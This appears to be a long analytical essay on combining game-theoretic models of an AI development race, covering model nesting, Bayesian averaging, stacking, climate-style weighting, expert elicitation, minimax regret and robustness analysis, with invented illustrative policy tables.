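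Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet Union boasted about its missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Also in 1957, the launch of Sputnik revealed a close race in space, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases fit the model's two kinds of danger, but they are mainly evidence about speed. The missile case shows a hurried build-up but is little evidence of whether anyone cut corners on safety.

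### A direct check of the ranking

A direct check contradicts the claim about low decisiveness. With μ still at 1.44, enmity still at 0.9 and *m* at 1.5, if every team takes full precautions, the team with the most reason to cut corners is one with capability 0. If it knows only its own capability, it expects to win 27 per cent of the time. Cutting safety by ε would lose it 0.27ε because its wins would be less safe and gain it 0.25ε from additional wins, so it stays careful. Stronger teams have even less reason to cut safety, so the risk of disaster is zero.

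If the same team learns that its rival is 1 ahead, it expects to win only 18 per cent of the time. Cutting safety would then lose it 0.18ε and gain it 0.20ε, so it makes the cut. Public information has made the race more dangerous even though decisiveness is low.

The difference is larger in the middle of the range. At *m* = 6, where the published risks are equal, a numerical solution gives a risk of about 35 per cent with private information and 44 per cent with public. The difference shrinks to zero as *m* approaches infinity, where Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give 49.5 per cent for both.

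The discrepancy probably comes from the published formula for private information, which calculates a team's chance of winning from the gap in capability, although performance decides the contest. When capabilities are private, stronger teams are more careful than weaker ones, so teams differ less in performance than in capability.

Whether private or public information is more dangerous can still depend on decisiveness, as Emery-Xu and colleagues say, but sometimes in the opposite direction to the one they describe. With μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk in the older contest is 56 per cent with private information and 42 per cent with public. At *m* = 2.5, the same reasoning as above gives no risk with private information and some risk with public.

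Because the older model is nested in the general one, this check required changing only one number. Nesting also made the mistake easy to miss, because the published formula exactly reproduces the older model as a special case, which is the obvious test of a general model. The formula is wrong only at the intermediate values that the general model was built to cover.

### What a parameter cannot connect

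Teams in the logistic contest choose their safety levels once, at the same time. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh note that questions about observing a rival and coordinating over time do not arise in Armstrong and colleagues' static race, and making the race less decisive doesn't introduce them. No value of *m* can represent a firm that stops because its rival has stopped, or one that learns too late that its rival has stopped.

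Starting with a dynamic model, as a supporter of nesting might suggest, would only move the structural uncertainty into the choice of general model. Fudenberg and Koh's model has a parameter for the speed of news, which runs from immediate detection to none at all. But it doesn't include the contest, because its firms advance at a fixed pace and never choose a level of precaution. To merge the two, a modeller would have to decide whether precautions slow a firm throughout the race or only at the end, and whether a firm that has stopped can still win. Neither paper answers these questions, and each set of answers produces a different general model.

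Solution concepts are harder still to connect. Quantal response approaches a Nash equilibrium as players make fewer mistakes, so one parameter can link the two. But there is no intermediate case between a Nash equilibrium and a binding bargain, or between a government that anticipates its rival's reply and a company that copies whatever worked last year. A modeller can add a parameter for the share of players who follow each rule, but must first write down and solve every rule separately, so the single model ends up containing an ensemble.

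Draper accepts that analysts can't always vary structure smoothly. One of the paper's examples uses twelve scenarios for the oil market, including a fall in OPEC production and a technological breakthrough. These scenarios have no natural order, and Draper treats them as a list.

Even on a smooth scale, the endpoints may need separate treatment. Tan's result, for example, depends on a state being certain that its rival will deploy if the state waits, and even slight doubt can overturn the result. A sweep that draws this probability evenly between 0 and 1 will almost never draw exactly 1, so it will leave out Tan's result even though the general model contains it. An analyst who thinks certainty is a realistic possibility has to run that case separately. In the discussion of Draper's paper, Andrew Grieve similarly argued that in medical trials it is often useful to treat the case of exactly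 no effect separately.

### Parameters that no evidence can fix

A general model also needs more numbers, and evidence may not be able to separate them. Suppose that researchers somehow observed two level teams, each choosing a safety level of 0.5. Level teams choose 2/(*me*), so this would fit any values of *m* and *e* whose product is 4. Two possibilities behave identically while the teams are level but differ greatly once one of them pulls ahead:

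| | Risk when level | Risk at a known gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *m* = 5, *e* = 0.8 | 50% | 33% |
| *m* = 10, *e* = 0.4 | 50% | 3% |

Statisticians can usually get further because they have data. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) describes a model of golf putting whose one-parameter version fitted the first data set well. A larger data set exposed its flaws, so the modellers added a parameter for errors in distance and a further error term. They concluded that bigger data need bigger models. *Defensive Model Expansion for Robust Bayesian Inference* (2025) builds on this tradition by adding a flexible component to a standard model, which can leave that model in place where it is adequate. Race modellers have no such data to show them which parameters to add or when to stop. They can still average over a guessed range for *m*, but Gelman and Yao (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, warn against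 averaging over a parameter that the analyst has not really modelled.

Extrapolation makes this worse. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched, engineers had data from 23 earlier flights, none launched below 53 °F, and needed to know how likely the rubber seals were to erode at 31 °F. Draper compared six models. Five fitted the earlier flights almost equally well, but their predictions for 31 °F differed widely. An earlier analysis with a single model had put the chance of erosion between 50 and 100 per cent. Combining the six models widened that range to between 33 and 100 per cent.

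Draper reports that a continuous expansion gave similar results to the list of six models. At least in that case, allowing for several structures mattered more than whether the analyst nested or listed them. Michael Lavine warned that many more warm flights would have made the six-model forecast for 31 °F look almost certain without providing any direct evidence about cold launches. His warning applies to both methods. Data from today's competition between chatbots could create the same false confidence about a race for much more powerful systems.

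### The work left for an ensemble

Supporters of nesting do not claim it is always practical. Gelman (2013), in *Bayesian model averaging or fitting a larger model*, calls a larger model the right way to combine incompatible ones, but admits he does not usually build one. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, also prefer a larger model in principle, but developed a method for combining separate models because building the larger one takes so much work.

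It makes sense to nest AI race models wherever a parameter with a clear meaning connects them. The older contest and the logistic contest should be a single member of an ensemble, with decisiveness as an input, because listing them separately would count their shared assumptions twice. Models that differ in what players can do or how players decide should usually stay separate until someone can say what an intermediate case would mean.

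A hypothetical law requiring companies to publish test results for their unreleased AI systems shows why both race models are useful. In the logistic contest, the law would make private information public, which could lead close rivals to cut corners. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can sustain a safe pace more easily when they cannot hide new capabilities for long, so the law could help them slow down together. A sweep over either model alone would miss the effect found in the other. Running both would reveal the conflict and give a modeller good reason to build a larger model in which firms choose their precautions and can also respond to what they learn.

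## How to weight model families, or decide without weights

When race models give conflicting results about a law, such as one that makes companies publish test results, a government still has to pass or reject it, so someone must decide how much each model should count. A model weight is the share of influence an analyst gives to one model or family when combining results, and the weights add up to 1.

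Suppose that three families give these risks of disaster under two invented policies:

| | First family | Second family | Third family |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy X** | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| **Policy Y** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Policy X works very well if the first family is right and badly if the third is. Policy Y gives much the same risk in all three. The average risks depend on the weights:

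| Weights | Policy X | Policy Y | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.300 | 0.267 | Y |
| 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.26 | X |
| Equal, with a near-copy of the first model added | 0.25 | 0.2625 | X |

In the last row, a researcher has published a slight variation on the first model that gives the same two risks, and the analyst counts all four models equally. The recommendation changes even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, warns that people can game a decision by adding redundant model runs, which drown out other views. Redundant models can also accumulate without any such intent, because researchers like to build on well-known models.

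### Weights as probabilities

Supporters of Bayesian model averaging treat a model as a hypothesis like any other. It starts with some probability of being true, and evidence raises or lowers that probability. The weight on model *k* is:

P(model *k* | data) = P(data | model *k*) × P(model *k*) / Σⱼ [P(data | model *j*) × P(model *j*)]

P(data | model *k*) is the probability of the observed data under model *k*, averaged over the parameter values the analyst thought possible before seeing the data. If the starting probabilities are right, no other way of combining the models does better on average than Bayesian model averaging.

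Suppose the three families start with equal weights, and then one company pauses and its main rival pauses too. If this event had a probability of 0.6 under the first family and 0.2 under each of the others, the new weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the analyst switches from Y to X. A second such event would raise the first family's weight to 0.82. But if both events had the same cause, such as pressure from one government, the analyst would be counting one piece of evidence twice.

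The weights also depend on the parameter ranges, as the previous section explained. If a wider range made the first family look ten times less probable, its weight would fall from 0.6 to 0.13, and Y would again be better.

Bayesian averaging also assumes that one of the models on the list is true, because the weights are probabilities that add up to 1 across the list. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that all three families are wrong. The weights then become 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, with the other 0.5 on a case for which the table has no risk figures. Policy X is ahead by 0.04 on average if one of the families is right. Y would therefore be the better choice if it were ahead by more than 0.04 in the missing case, but nobody can calculate Y's lead there.

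More data can make this worse. Suppose that one rival slowed down on 100 recorded occasions and the other followed on 60 of them. Model A had put the chance of following at 90 per cent and model B at 30 per cent. Both are wrong, but B fits the records better, and if the models started with equal weight, Bayesian averaging now favours B by about 150,000 to 1. The combined forecast for the next occasion is therefore almost exactly 30 per cent, half the rate in the records. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, by Yao and colleagues, describes the general result that when the true model is missing, Bayesian averaging eventually puts all the weight on whichever listed model is closest to it.

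No AI race has been completed, so analysts would have to apply the formula to evidence such as release dates, announced pauses and figures for safety spending. But most race models don't give a probability for events like these. If an analyst added those probabilities, the weights would reflect the additions as well as the models.

### Weights that forecast well

Stacking avoids the question of which model is true. Its supporters look for the mixture of models that would have forecast the data best, and they score each forecast on an observation that the models had not been fitted to. The weights are the ones that maximise

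Σᵢ log [Σₖ *w*ₖ × P(observation *i* | all the other observations, model *k*)],

where no weight is negative and they add up to 1. In the example of the 100 occasions, the best mixture gives A and B half the weight each, because the average of 90 and 30 per cent is the observed 60. These weights don't mean that each model has an even chance of being true. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) gives a Bayesian justification for choosing models by this kind of test when the true one isn't on the list.

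Stacking also works well when some models are near-copies of others. Yao and colleagues simulated data from a bell curve centred on 3.4 and used eight candidate models, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Then they added more and more copies of the candidate centred on 4. Under Bayesian averaging, each copy gave that candidate more weight, and the forecasts got worse. The stacked forecast stayed the same, since a duplicate doesn't make any new mixture possible. They note that Bayesians can also reduce the problem with "dilution priors", which give less initial weight to models that closely resemble others.

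Stacking needs repeated observations of the same kind of event. Yao and colleagues found their scoring method unreliable with fewer than about five data points per parameter. Abraham and colleagues' one-shot model has four parameters, so by that rule of thumb it would need about 20 observed races.

An analyst could stack race models on data from the laboratory race instead, but the mixture would then forecast how people play in that experiment rather than how governments behave. Even a mixture that was fitted to data from real governments and forecast their ordinary behaviour well might forecast poorly under a new policy. In the example, the equal mixture of A and B matches how often rivals have followed a slowdown, but A and B could still be wrong about how a treaty would change that frequency.

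### Weights for performance and independence

Climate scientists often want to reward models that match the observed climate and avoid counting similar models twice. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, do both with one formula. Before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, model *i* receives

*w*ᵢ = exp(−(*D*ᵢ/σ_D)²) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−(*S*ᵢⱼ/σ_S)²)),

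where the sum covers every other model *j*. *D*ᵢ is the model's distance from the observations, so a poor match makes the top of the fraction smaller. *S*ᵢⱼ is its distance from model *j*, so a close relative makes the bottom larger. The constants σ_D and σ_S determine how near counts as close.

Suppose that all the models in the policy table match the observations equally well and that the first model has an exact copy. The distance between the two is 0, so the denominator is 2 for each. If the other models are all far apart, it is 1 for the rest. The original and its copy therefore share the weight of one model, and the choice goes back to Y.

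The result for a near-copy depends on σ_S. If the distance between the two models equals σ_S, their combined weight is 42 per cent, and Y is still better. If the distance is more than about 1.27 times σ_S, their combined weight is over 45 per cent, and X is better. The choice of policy can therefore depend on what the analyst counts as a copy.

Brunner and colleagues could set both constants from data. For one, they used climate models with several runs that differ only in their starting conditions, which show how far apart two versions of the same model can be. For the other, σ_D, they treated each model in turn as if it were the real world and weighted the others by how well they matched it. They then chose the strongest weighting for which the forecast range still contained the "real" warming in 80 per cent of cases. The performance scores came from temperature and air pressure between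 1980 and 2014. In a high-emissions scenario, the weights lowered the average warming projected for the end of the century from 4.1 to 3.7 °C.

Race modellers have nothing to calculate *D*ᵢ from, but they could use the independence half of the formula by measuring how differently two models respond to the same inputs. They could also use the test that treats one model as reality. The analyst would generate a few years of company behaviour from one race model, use it to weight the others, and check whether the weighted ensemble predicted the first model's risk of disaster better than an unweighted one. If weighting did not help, collecting the same kind of data from real companies would probably be wasted effort. The method could pass this test and still fail in reality, because the real race may not resemble any of the models.

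Some climate scientists do the opposite and give more weight to models close to the average, because they think a result shared by many models is more reliable. Whether this is reasonable depends on whether agreement among the models is evidence that the result is correct.

### How climate scientists gave up equal votes

For years, the IPCC mostly weighted climate models equally, a practice climate scientists call "model democracy". Gavin Schmidt points out in *#NotAllModels* (2021) that everyone knew the models shared code and assumptions and were not a systematic sample of the possibilities. But equal weighting did little harm in practice, because the previous generation of models happened to give a reasonable range for climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Their range was 2.1 to 4.6 °C, close to the 2 to 4.5 °C that scientists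 thought reasonable on other evidence.

The match ended with the next generation, CMIP6. Schmidt counted 50 models, 8 of which had a sensitivity above 5 °C, the top of the IPCC's "very likely" range. Most of these "hot" models came from highly respected groups and reproduced today's climate very well. But high-sensitivity models tended to reproduce past warming poorly, and those tested on the last ice age had trouble with that too.

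The IPCC's 2021 report therefore stopped using the plain average for its temperature projections, and Schmidt wrote that it had "finally buried" model democracy. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022) explains that the IPCC combined three studies, which had weighted the models by how well they matched observed temperatures, with a simpler model tuned to the best estimate of sensitivity. The resulting projections for 2100 were 0.2 to 0.7 °C lower than the plain average, depending on emissions.

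*Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature* by the same researchers as the Carbon Brief article, urged others to follow. It suggested a simple screen based on the transient climate response, which is the warming reached by the time carbon dioxide doubles if it rises by 1 per cent a year. Researchers would drop any model whose response was outside 1.4 to 2.2 °C, which would remove about 40 per cent of the ensemble. The hot models would still be useful for studying unlikely but severe outcomes, because there was more than a 5 per cent chance that sensitivity was above 5 °C.

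More recent evidence has weakened the case against these models. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, found that natural fluctuations had reduced warming in recent decades, so studies based on that warming had penalized the hot models too heavily. They also used satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the atmosphere, which begin in 2001. Their new range for the transient response is 1.9 to 2.6 °C, above the IPCC's best estimate of 1.8 °C.

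This may not be the last revision. Gyuleva and colleagues caution that estimates from shorter and more recent trends are much more uncertain. In *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026), Gyuleva said the results need confirmation from other sources, and another climate scientist was not yet convinced that the satellite trends are a good way to judge models.

Climate scientists had more than a century of temperature records and independent evidence from the distant past, and they may still have lowered the weight of the wrong models because of a few unusually cool decades. Race modellers have much less data and could easily make a similar mistake. Several years without a disaster would raise the weight of models in which disasters are rare, but those years might be due to luck, or to AI systems too weak to do much damage.

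### Equal weights for each family

An analyst with no data favoring one family over another could give each an equal share of the weight, for example by drawing a family at random and then a model within it. If there are *F* families and a family contains *n* models, each of its models gets a weight of 1/(*F* × *n*). The argument for equal shares is only that nobody has evidence to justify unequal ones.

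In the policy table, the near-copy joins the first family and gets half of that family's one-third weight, so Y is still the choice. Climate scientists also weight models by family. Gyuleva and colleagues gave each family of climate models equal weight so that centres with several versions would not dominate, and found that their results hardly changed without this weighting.

This method needs no observations, but someone has to decide what counts as a family. If the analyst splits the first family in two, each of the four families gets a weight of a quarter and X is better, by 0.25 to 0.2625. Merging the second and third families has the same effect. Race models can often be grouped in more than one way. Han and colleagues' evolutionary model and Armstrong and colleagues' contest could count as two families because the teams reason differently, or as one because both describe trading safety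 for speed.

The analyst should therefore fix the list of families before seeing the results, and then check whether a reasonable regrouping would change the choice.

### Asking experts

People who have worked in AI companies or negotiated treaties know things that aren't in any dataset. Supporters of expert judgement see this as a reason to let them set the weights. In the simplest method, each expert divides 100 per cent among the families and the analyst averages the answers. If expert *j*'s answer counts for a share *a*ⱼ of the average and gives family *k* a probability *p*ⱼₖ, the family's weight is Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*p*ⱼₖ.

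Three invented experts might answer as follows:

| | First family | Second family | Third family | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Economist** | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | X |
| **Diplomat** | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Y |
| **Historian** | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Y |
| **Average** | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | Y |

Experts can be near-copies of each other as easily as models can. If the analyst invites a second economist who trained in the same department as the first and gives the same answers, the first family's weight rises to 0.50 and the panel favours X.

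An analyst would ideally give more weight to better forecasters, but that requires a record of similar forecasts. RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) recalls that in 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One correctly predicted that businesses would communicate by electric transmission, while another predicted that three hours would be a long day's work. Nobody in 1893 could have known which to believe. Experts on AI races may have good records of predicting next year's chips or test scores, but no one has a record of predicting how such races end.

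Lempert and colleagues also doubt that people hold their knowledge as probabilities, especially when many uncertainties depend on one another. They think probabilities are more useful late in an analysis, after it has narrowed the problem to a few important uncertainties. A diplomat can more easily say whether a rival would keep racing during a pause than give a probability that "bargaining models" are right.

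### Choosing without weights

Lempert and colleagues would rather use an ensemble to test policies than to calculate an average. They call a policy robust if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. People who expect different futures can sometimes still agree on such a policy.

The simplest rule without weights is to pick the policy whose worst result is least bad. Policy X's highest risk in any model family is 0.50 and Policy Y's is 0.30, so the rule selects Y. The rule may appeal to people who think some dangers are too great to gamble on, but it ignores how much better X might do in the other families.

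Regret is a measure of what a wrong choice costs. A policy's regret in a given model is how much worse it does there than the best available policy would have done:

regret = risk under the policy − lowest risk under any available policy

| | First family | Second family | Third family | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy X** | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Policy Y** | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

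Under the minimax regret rule, described by the statistician Leonard Savage, we choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is Y. Adding a near-copy of the first model doesn't change the result under either rule, because a repeated column can't change the largest number in a row.

A policy with zero regret can still be dangerous, as Popper notes. Policy Y has no regret in the third family, where it still leaves a 30 per cent risk of disaster. Savage offered the rule only as a rule of thumb, for cases where people are vague about the probabilities and everyone agrees that some option's largest loss would be acceptably small. Few governments would call 15 percentage points of disaster risk acceptably small, so the policy table doesn't meet this condition.

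Lempert and colleagues list other faults that Savage acknowledged. The rule can be too sensitive to unlikely catastrophes, and it gives a view the same importance however many people hold it. It also often fails to put the options in a simple order. For example, suppose someone proposes a policy Z with risks of 0.02, 0.60 and 0.70. Z does terribly in two families, and its largest regret is 0.40, so the rule would never select it. But Z does so well in the first family that it raises Y's regret there from 0.15 to 0.23, while X's largest regret stays at 0.20. Adding Z therefore makes the rule select X instead of Y, even though nobody would adopt Z.

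The choice between X and Y can also depend on how the same six numbers are expressed. Lempert and colleagues suggest that it is sometimes better to measure regret in proportion to the best possible result, since losing $100 matters more to someone who could have earned $200 than to someone who could have earned a million. If the result is the chance of avoiding disaster, this measure favours Y, whose largest regret is 17 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for X. If the result is the risk of disaster, it favours X, whose largest regret is 67 per cent, compared with 150 per cent for Y, because Y's risk in the first family is two and a half times X's.

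Because of faults like these, Lempert and colleagues search for policies with small regret in most futures instead of applying the minimax rule mechanically. They then look for the conditions under which each policy fails and try to improve it. The people involved must still decide which failures they can accept.

### The power of an extreme model

Rules without weights are unaffected by duplicate families but very sensitive to outliers. Suppose the analyst adds a fourth family in which the risk is 0.10 under policy X and 0.60 under policy Y, perhaps because Y provokes an attack. Policy Y now has both the highest risk, 0.60, and the largest regret, 0.50, so both rules switch to X.

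They would switch even if everyone thought the fourth family had one chance in a million of being right. With weights, its influence would depend on how plausible it was. If the other three families shared the remaining weight equally, X would be the better choice only if the fourth family's weight were above 6.25 per cent.

Leaving a family out can matter just as much. Without the third family in the original table, X's largest regret is only 0.05, so the regret rule selects X. The worst-case rule still selects Y, whose worst case is 0.25 compared with 0.30 for X. Anyone who controls the list of models can therefore influence the decision without assigning any weights.

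Lempert and colleagues advise analysts to err on the side of including futures that may be implausible, because a possibility dismissed too early might turn out to be decisive. If the decision seems to depend on one scenario, the analyst should examine it closely and remove it if it proves implausible. This is sensible, but it brings back a cruder judgement about probability, because each family either keeps its full influence on the result or is removed and has none. For a race model, the analyst would have to examine the mechanism. With the fourth family, that means checking whether policy Y really would provoke an attack, and whether the other three families had left out the option to attack by assumption.

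### The weights at which the choice flips

An analyst can also avoid choosing weights by reporting which ones would change the decision. Lempert and colleagues recommend this to anyone who does use probabilities, and the algebra is short. If the families have weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, policy X has the lower average risk when

0.15*w*₁ > 0.05*w*₂ + 0.20*w*₃.

The left side is X's advantage in the first family, and the right side is its disadvantage in the other two. The flip point for the first family depends on how the others divide the remaining weight:

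| Remaining weight | X is better if the first family's weight exceeds |
|---|---|
| All on the second family | 25% |
| Divided equally | 45% |
| All on the third family | 57% |

A government that gives the first family less than 25 per cent should choose Y whatever it thinks of the other two, and one that gives it more than 57 per cent should choose X. The economist and the diplomat on the panel can see why they disagree about the policy, and what evidence would help, without agreeing on a number. For example, showing that the third family is implausible would lower the flip point to 25 per cent, which could settle the argument for X even if the economist had exaggerated the case for the first family.

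The flip point is only as reliable as the risks in the table. With the remaining weight divided equally among the other families, the flip point would fall from 45 to 33 per cent if better parameter estimates reduced X's risk in the third family from 0.50 to 0.40, and the policies would then tie under equal weights. If that risk rose to 0.60, the flip point would be 54 per cent. An analyst should therefore report a range of flip points covering the plausible parameter values. Such ranges are hard to show in a table when there are many families and policies, but a computer can still search for the smallest change in the weights that would reverse the choice.

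### When every model may be wrong

None of these methods addresses the possibility that every model on the list is wrong, which economists and statisticians call misspecification. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) separates three things that a single set of weights does not distinguish: how uncertain a person is about which model is right, how much they dislike that uncertainty, and how much they fear that no model on the list is right.

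The policy table shows why it helps to keep beliefs separate from attitudes to risk. Two people can agree on every weight and every risk and still choose different policies. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, X has the lower average risk, so someone who minimizes average risk chooses X. A minister with the same beliefs might especially dislike the chance of ending up in a very dangerous world. One way to represent this is to square each family's risk before averaging, so that high risks count for more. The averages are then 0.074 for X and 0.068 for Y, and the minister chooses Y.

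The possibility that the whole list is wrong affects the choice differently. If the minister adds the same safety margin to the average risk of both policies, their ranking stays the same. It changes only if one policy gets a larger margin because it relies more heavily on the models being right. Suppose X depends on a precise threshold in the first family and Y doesn't. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, an extra margin of more than 0.04 on X would reverse the choice. The minister still has to judge how large the margin should be, but that judgement is visible.

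*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) addresses a related problem, how to estimate a quantity when the model of the data is wrong. It assumes that the quantity still has a true value, as the average effect of a treatment does even if a researcher has described the experiment badly. The risk of disaster under a policy is such a quantity. Enmity and decisiveness may not be, because they may have no correct value if rivals don't compete in anything like a contest. This is another reason to combine race models through their predictions about policies rather than their internal parameters.

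A government might hope to avoid the problem by learning as it goes. Lempert and colleagues favour adaptive strategies, which change in planned ways as evidence arrives. Suppose a plan starts with policy Y and switches to X if the rivals turn out to behave as the first family predicts. If the delay adds some risk, the plan's risks under the three families might be 0.15, 0.25 and 0.30. Its largest regret is then only 0.05, and it has a lower average risk than either X or Y, whether the families are weighted equally or at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

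A plan that adapts to new evidence works only if the evidence arrives before an irreversible step. It may arrive too late in a preemption game, where each player fears that another will take such a step first. Flexibility can also weaken a threat or a promise. Lempert and colleagues mention the game of chicken, in which a driver who visibly cannot swerve may win.

Learning can also go wrong when the list of models omits the true one. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies Thompson sampling, in which a decision-maker repeatedly picks a model at random according to current beliefs and does whatever is best in that model. Total regret grows very slowly when the list contains the true model. The paper examines how beliefs and choices develop when the true model is missing, a case researchers understand much less well.

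Even if one of the first two families in the policy table is right, a government that started with policy Y could not learn which one from the number of disasters, because the risk of disaster under Y is 0.25 in both. The difference matters because X would be much better than Y in one family and slightly worse in the other. The government would have to watch how the rivals behave instead, so the models need to predict behaviour during the race as well as the risk at the end.

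## What agreement among race models shows

If every model in an ensemble favours the same policy, how the models are weighted doesn't matter, because any weighted average will favour it too. But the agreement may be weak evidence that the policy would work. Philosophers of science call a result robust when it holds in several models with different assumptions, and they have argued for decades about whether a robust result deserves more trust.

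### Truth from independent lies

In 1966, the population biologist Richard Levins argued for trusting robust results, meaning those that hold across different models. Every model of a living population contains false simplifications, so a modeller can't tell from one model whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. If they lead to similar results, those results depend less on the details of any one model.

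*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2005) illustrates the idea with models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, prey multiply at a rate *r* and predators die at a rate *m*. The number *a* measures how easily predators catch prey, and *b* measures how many new predators each catch supports. Both populations rise and fall in cycles, but on average there are *m*/(*ab*) prey and *r*/*a* predators. A pesticide that harms both species lowers *r* and raises *m*, so it leaves more prey and fewer predators.

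Limiting the prey's food supply stops the endless cycles, but the pesticide has the same kind of effect. In this example, *a* and *b* are both 0.1, the pesticide lowers *r* from 1 to 0.8 and raises *m* from 0.5 to 0.7, and the limited food could support 200 prey:

| | Before the pesticide | After the pesticide |
|---|---|---|
| **Unlimited food** | 50 prey, 10 predators | 70 prey, 8 predators |
| **Limited food** | 50 prey, 7.5 predators | 70 prey, 5.2 predators |

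The result also holds when predators can eat only so much. Ecologists call it the Volterra principle.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, replied that agreement among models is not in itself evidence about the world. If we know one of the models is true, anything they all imply must be true. But if we know they are all false, or don't know whether any of them is true, a shared result may reflect only something the models have in common. Race modellers can't claim to know that one of their models is true, since all the models simplify heavily.

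Orzack and Sober also pointed out that if two models imply the same result, evidence that merely favours one model over the other does not test that result. For example, if contest and bargaining models all favoured a treaty, learning that real governments bargain would not test whether the treaty works.

### When agreement would be evidence

Agreement could still be evidence if the models' errors were independent. Suppose an analyst gives a treaty a 50 per cent chance of reducing the risk of disaster. Suppose also that each race model has an 80 per cent chance of favouring the treaty if the treaty would reduce the risk, and a 40 per cent chance if it wouldn't. One favourable model raises the analyst's estimate to 67 per cent. Four raise it to 94 per cent if their errors are independent. But if all four get the result from one shared assumption, the last three add no evidence and the estimate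 should stay at 67 per cent.

*The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris 2021) explains why models rarely have this independence. If several bathroom scales from different makers all show 300 pounds, it would be an unlikely coincidence for them all to be wrong in the same way. They agree because the same weight is pressing on each one. The real effect of a treaty has no similar connection to a model's output. And if two models share their central assumptions, a result in one is a reason to expect it in the other, whether or not the result is true.

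Harris criticises a defence of Levins by Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*. They divide a model's assumptions into three kinds. Substantial assumptions describe the causes the modeller thinks are at work. Galilean assumptions deliberately leave out other causes, as a physicist might ignore air resistance. Tractability assumptions only make the mathematics solvable, and modellers hope that their falsehood does not distort the results. Kuorikoski and colleagues think that changing the tractability assumptions is a good way to test this.

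Their main example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one region. It assumes that large-scale production is cheaper, that goods cost something to transport and that some workers can't move. To keep the mathematics simple, it also assumes that part of each shipment melts away like an iceberg. Later economists replaced the melting goods with an ordinary transport charge and changed the formula for consumers' preferences, and industry still gathered under the same conditions. When others added a cost of transporting farm goods, the result changed. Kuorikoski and colleagues regard this as discovering another cause that the original model had left out.

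A check of this kind can raise confidence that a result follows from a model's central assumptions, but not that those assumptions are realistic. Suppose an analyst is 60 per cent sure that the central assumptions are realistic and, if they are, 50 per cent sure that the result follows from them without depending on the simplifications. The result then has 30 per cent support. If new versions of the model raise the second figure to 90 per cent, the support rises to 54 per cent. Further versions can't raise it above 60 per cent, the analyst's confidence in the central assumptions. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that robustness would be worth nothing if the central assumptions had no empirical merit.

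Weisberg also denies that comparing models confirms anything by itself. In this account, the comparison identifies a conditional claim that, other things being equal, a system with a certain structure will behave in a certain way. Our confidence in the claim comes from past success in using the same kind of mathematics to describe such systems. To apply the claim to a real system, we still have to show that the system has that structure and that nothing else overrides the effect. Race modellers have less past success to draw on. In the laboratory race, for example, people behaved almost identically whether risk dominance favoured safe or unsafe conduct.

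### Counting independent models

Philosophers also disagree about what agreement among climate models shows. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) asked whether agreement makes a claim about future climate likely to be true, justifies much more confidence in it, or makes the evidence for it more secure. Agreement could show that the claim was likely to be true if we had good reason to think that at least one of the models was right about it. It could justify much more confidence if the models were much more likely to agree when the claim was true than when it was false. For the evidence to be more secure, it would have to hold up even if some of the assumptions behind it turned out to be wrong. Parker concluded that agreement among the climate models of the time didn't justify any of these inferences for interesting claims about the future.

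The philosopher Dethier thinks that Parker is generally right, but that agreement can be informative when the competing claims exclude each other. If every model puts future warming between 3 and 4 °C, they all agree that it will be in that range, but they agree just as completely that it will be between 2 and 5 °C, which is much more likely to be true. Those two claims don't exclude each other. The claims that a treaty raises the risk of disaster and that it lowers the risk do, which is another reason to compare the direction of race models' results before their size.

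Dependence between models also reduces the effective size of an ensemble. *On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2010) compared how 24 climate models reproduced broad features of the twentieth-century climate. Two methods of estimating the models' unique information both gave an effective number of models much smaller than 24. Each additional model contributed less new information. This was partly because some models came from the same research centre, but all the models had some similarities.

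A simple formula shows how quickly this happens. If the errors of *n* models are equally large and every pair has a correlation of *c*, averaging the models reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

| Correlation between errors | 24 models | 54 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 54 |
| 0.1 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

At a correlation of 0.3, expanding an ensemble from 24 models to 54, the number of structures in the earlier example, would add almost nothing. Even an infinite number of models would be equivalent to only 3.3 independent ones.

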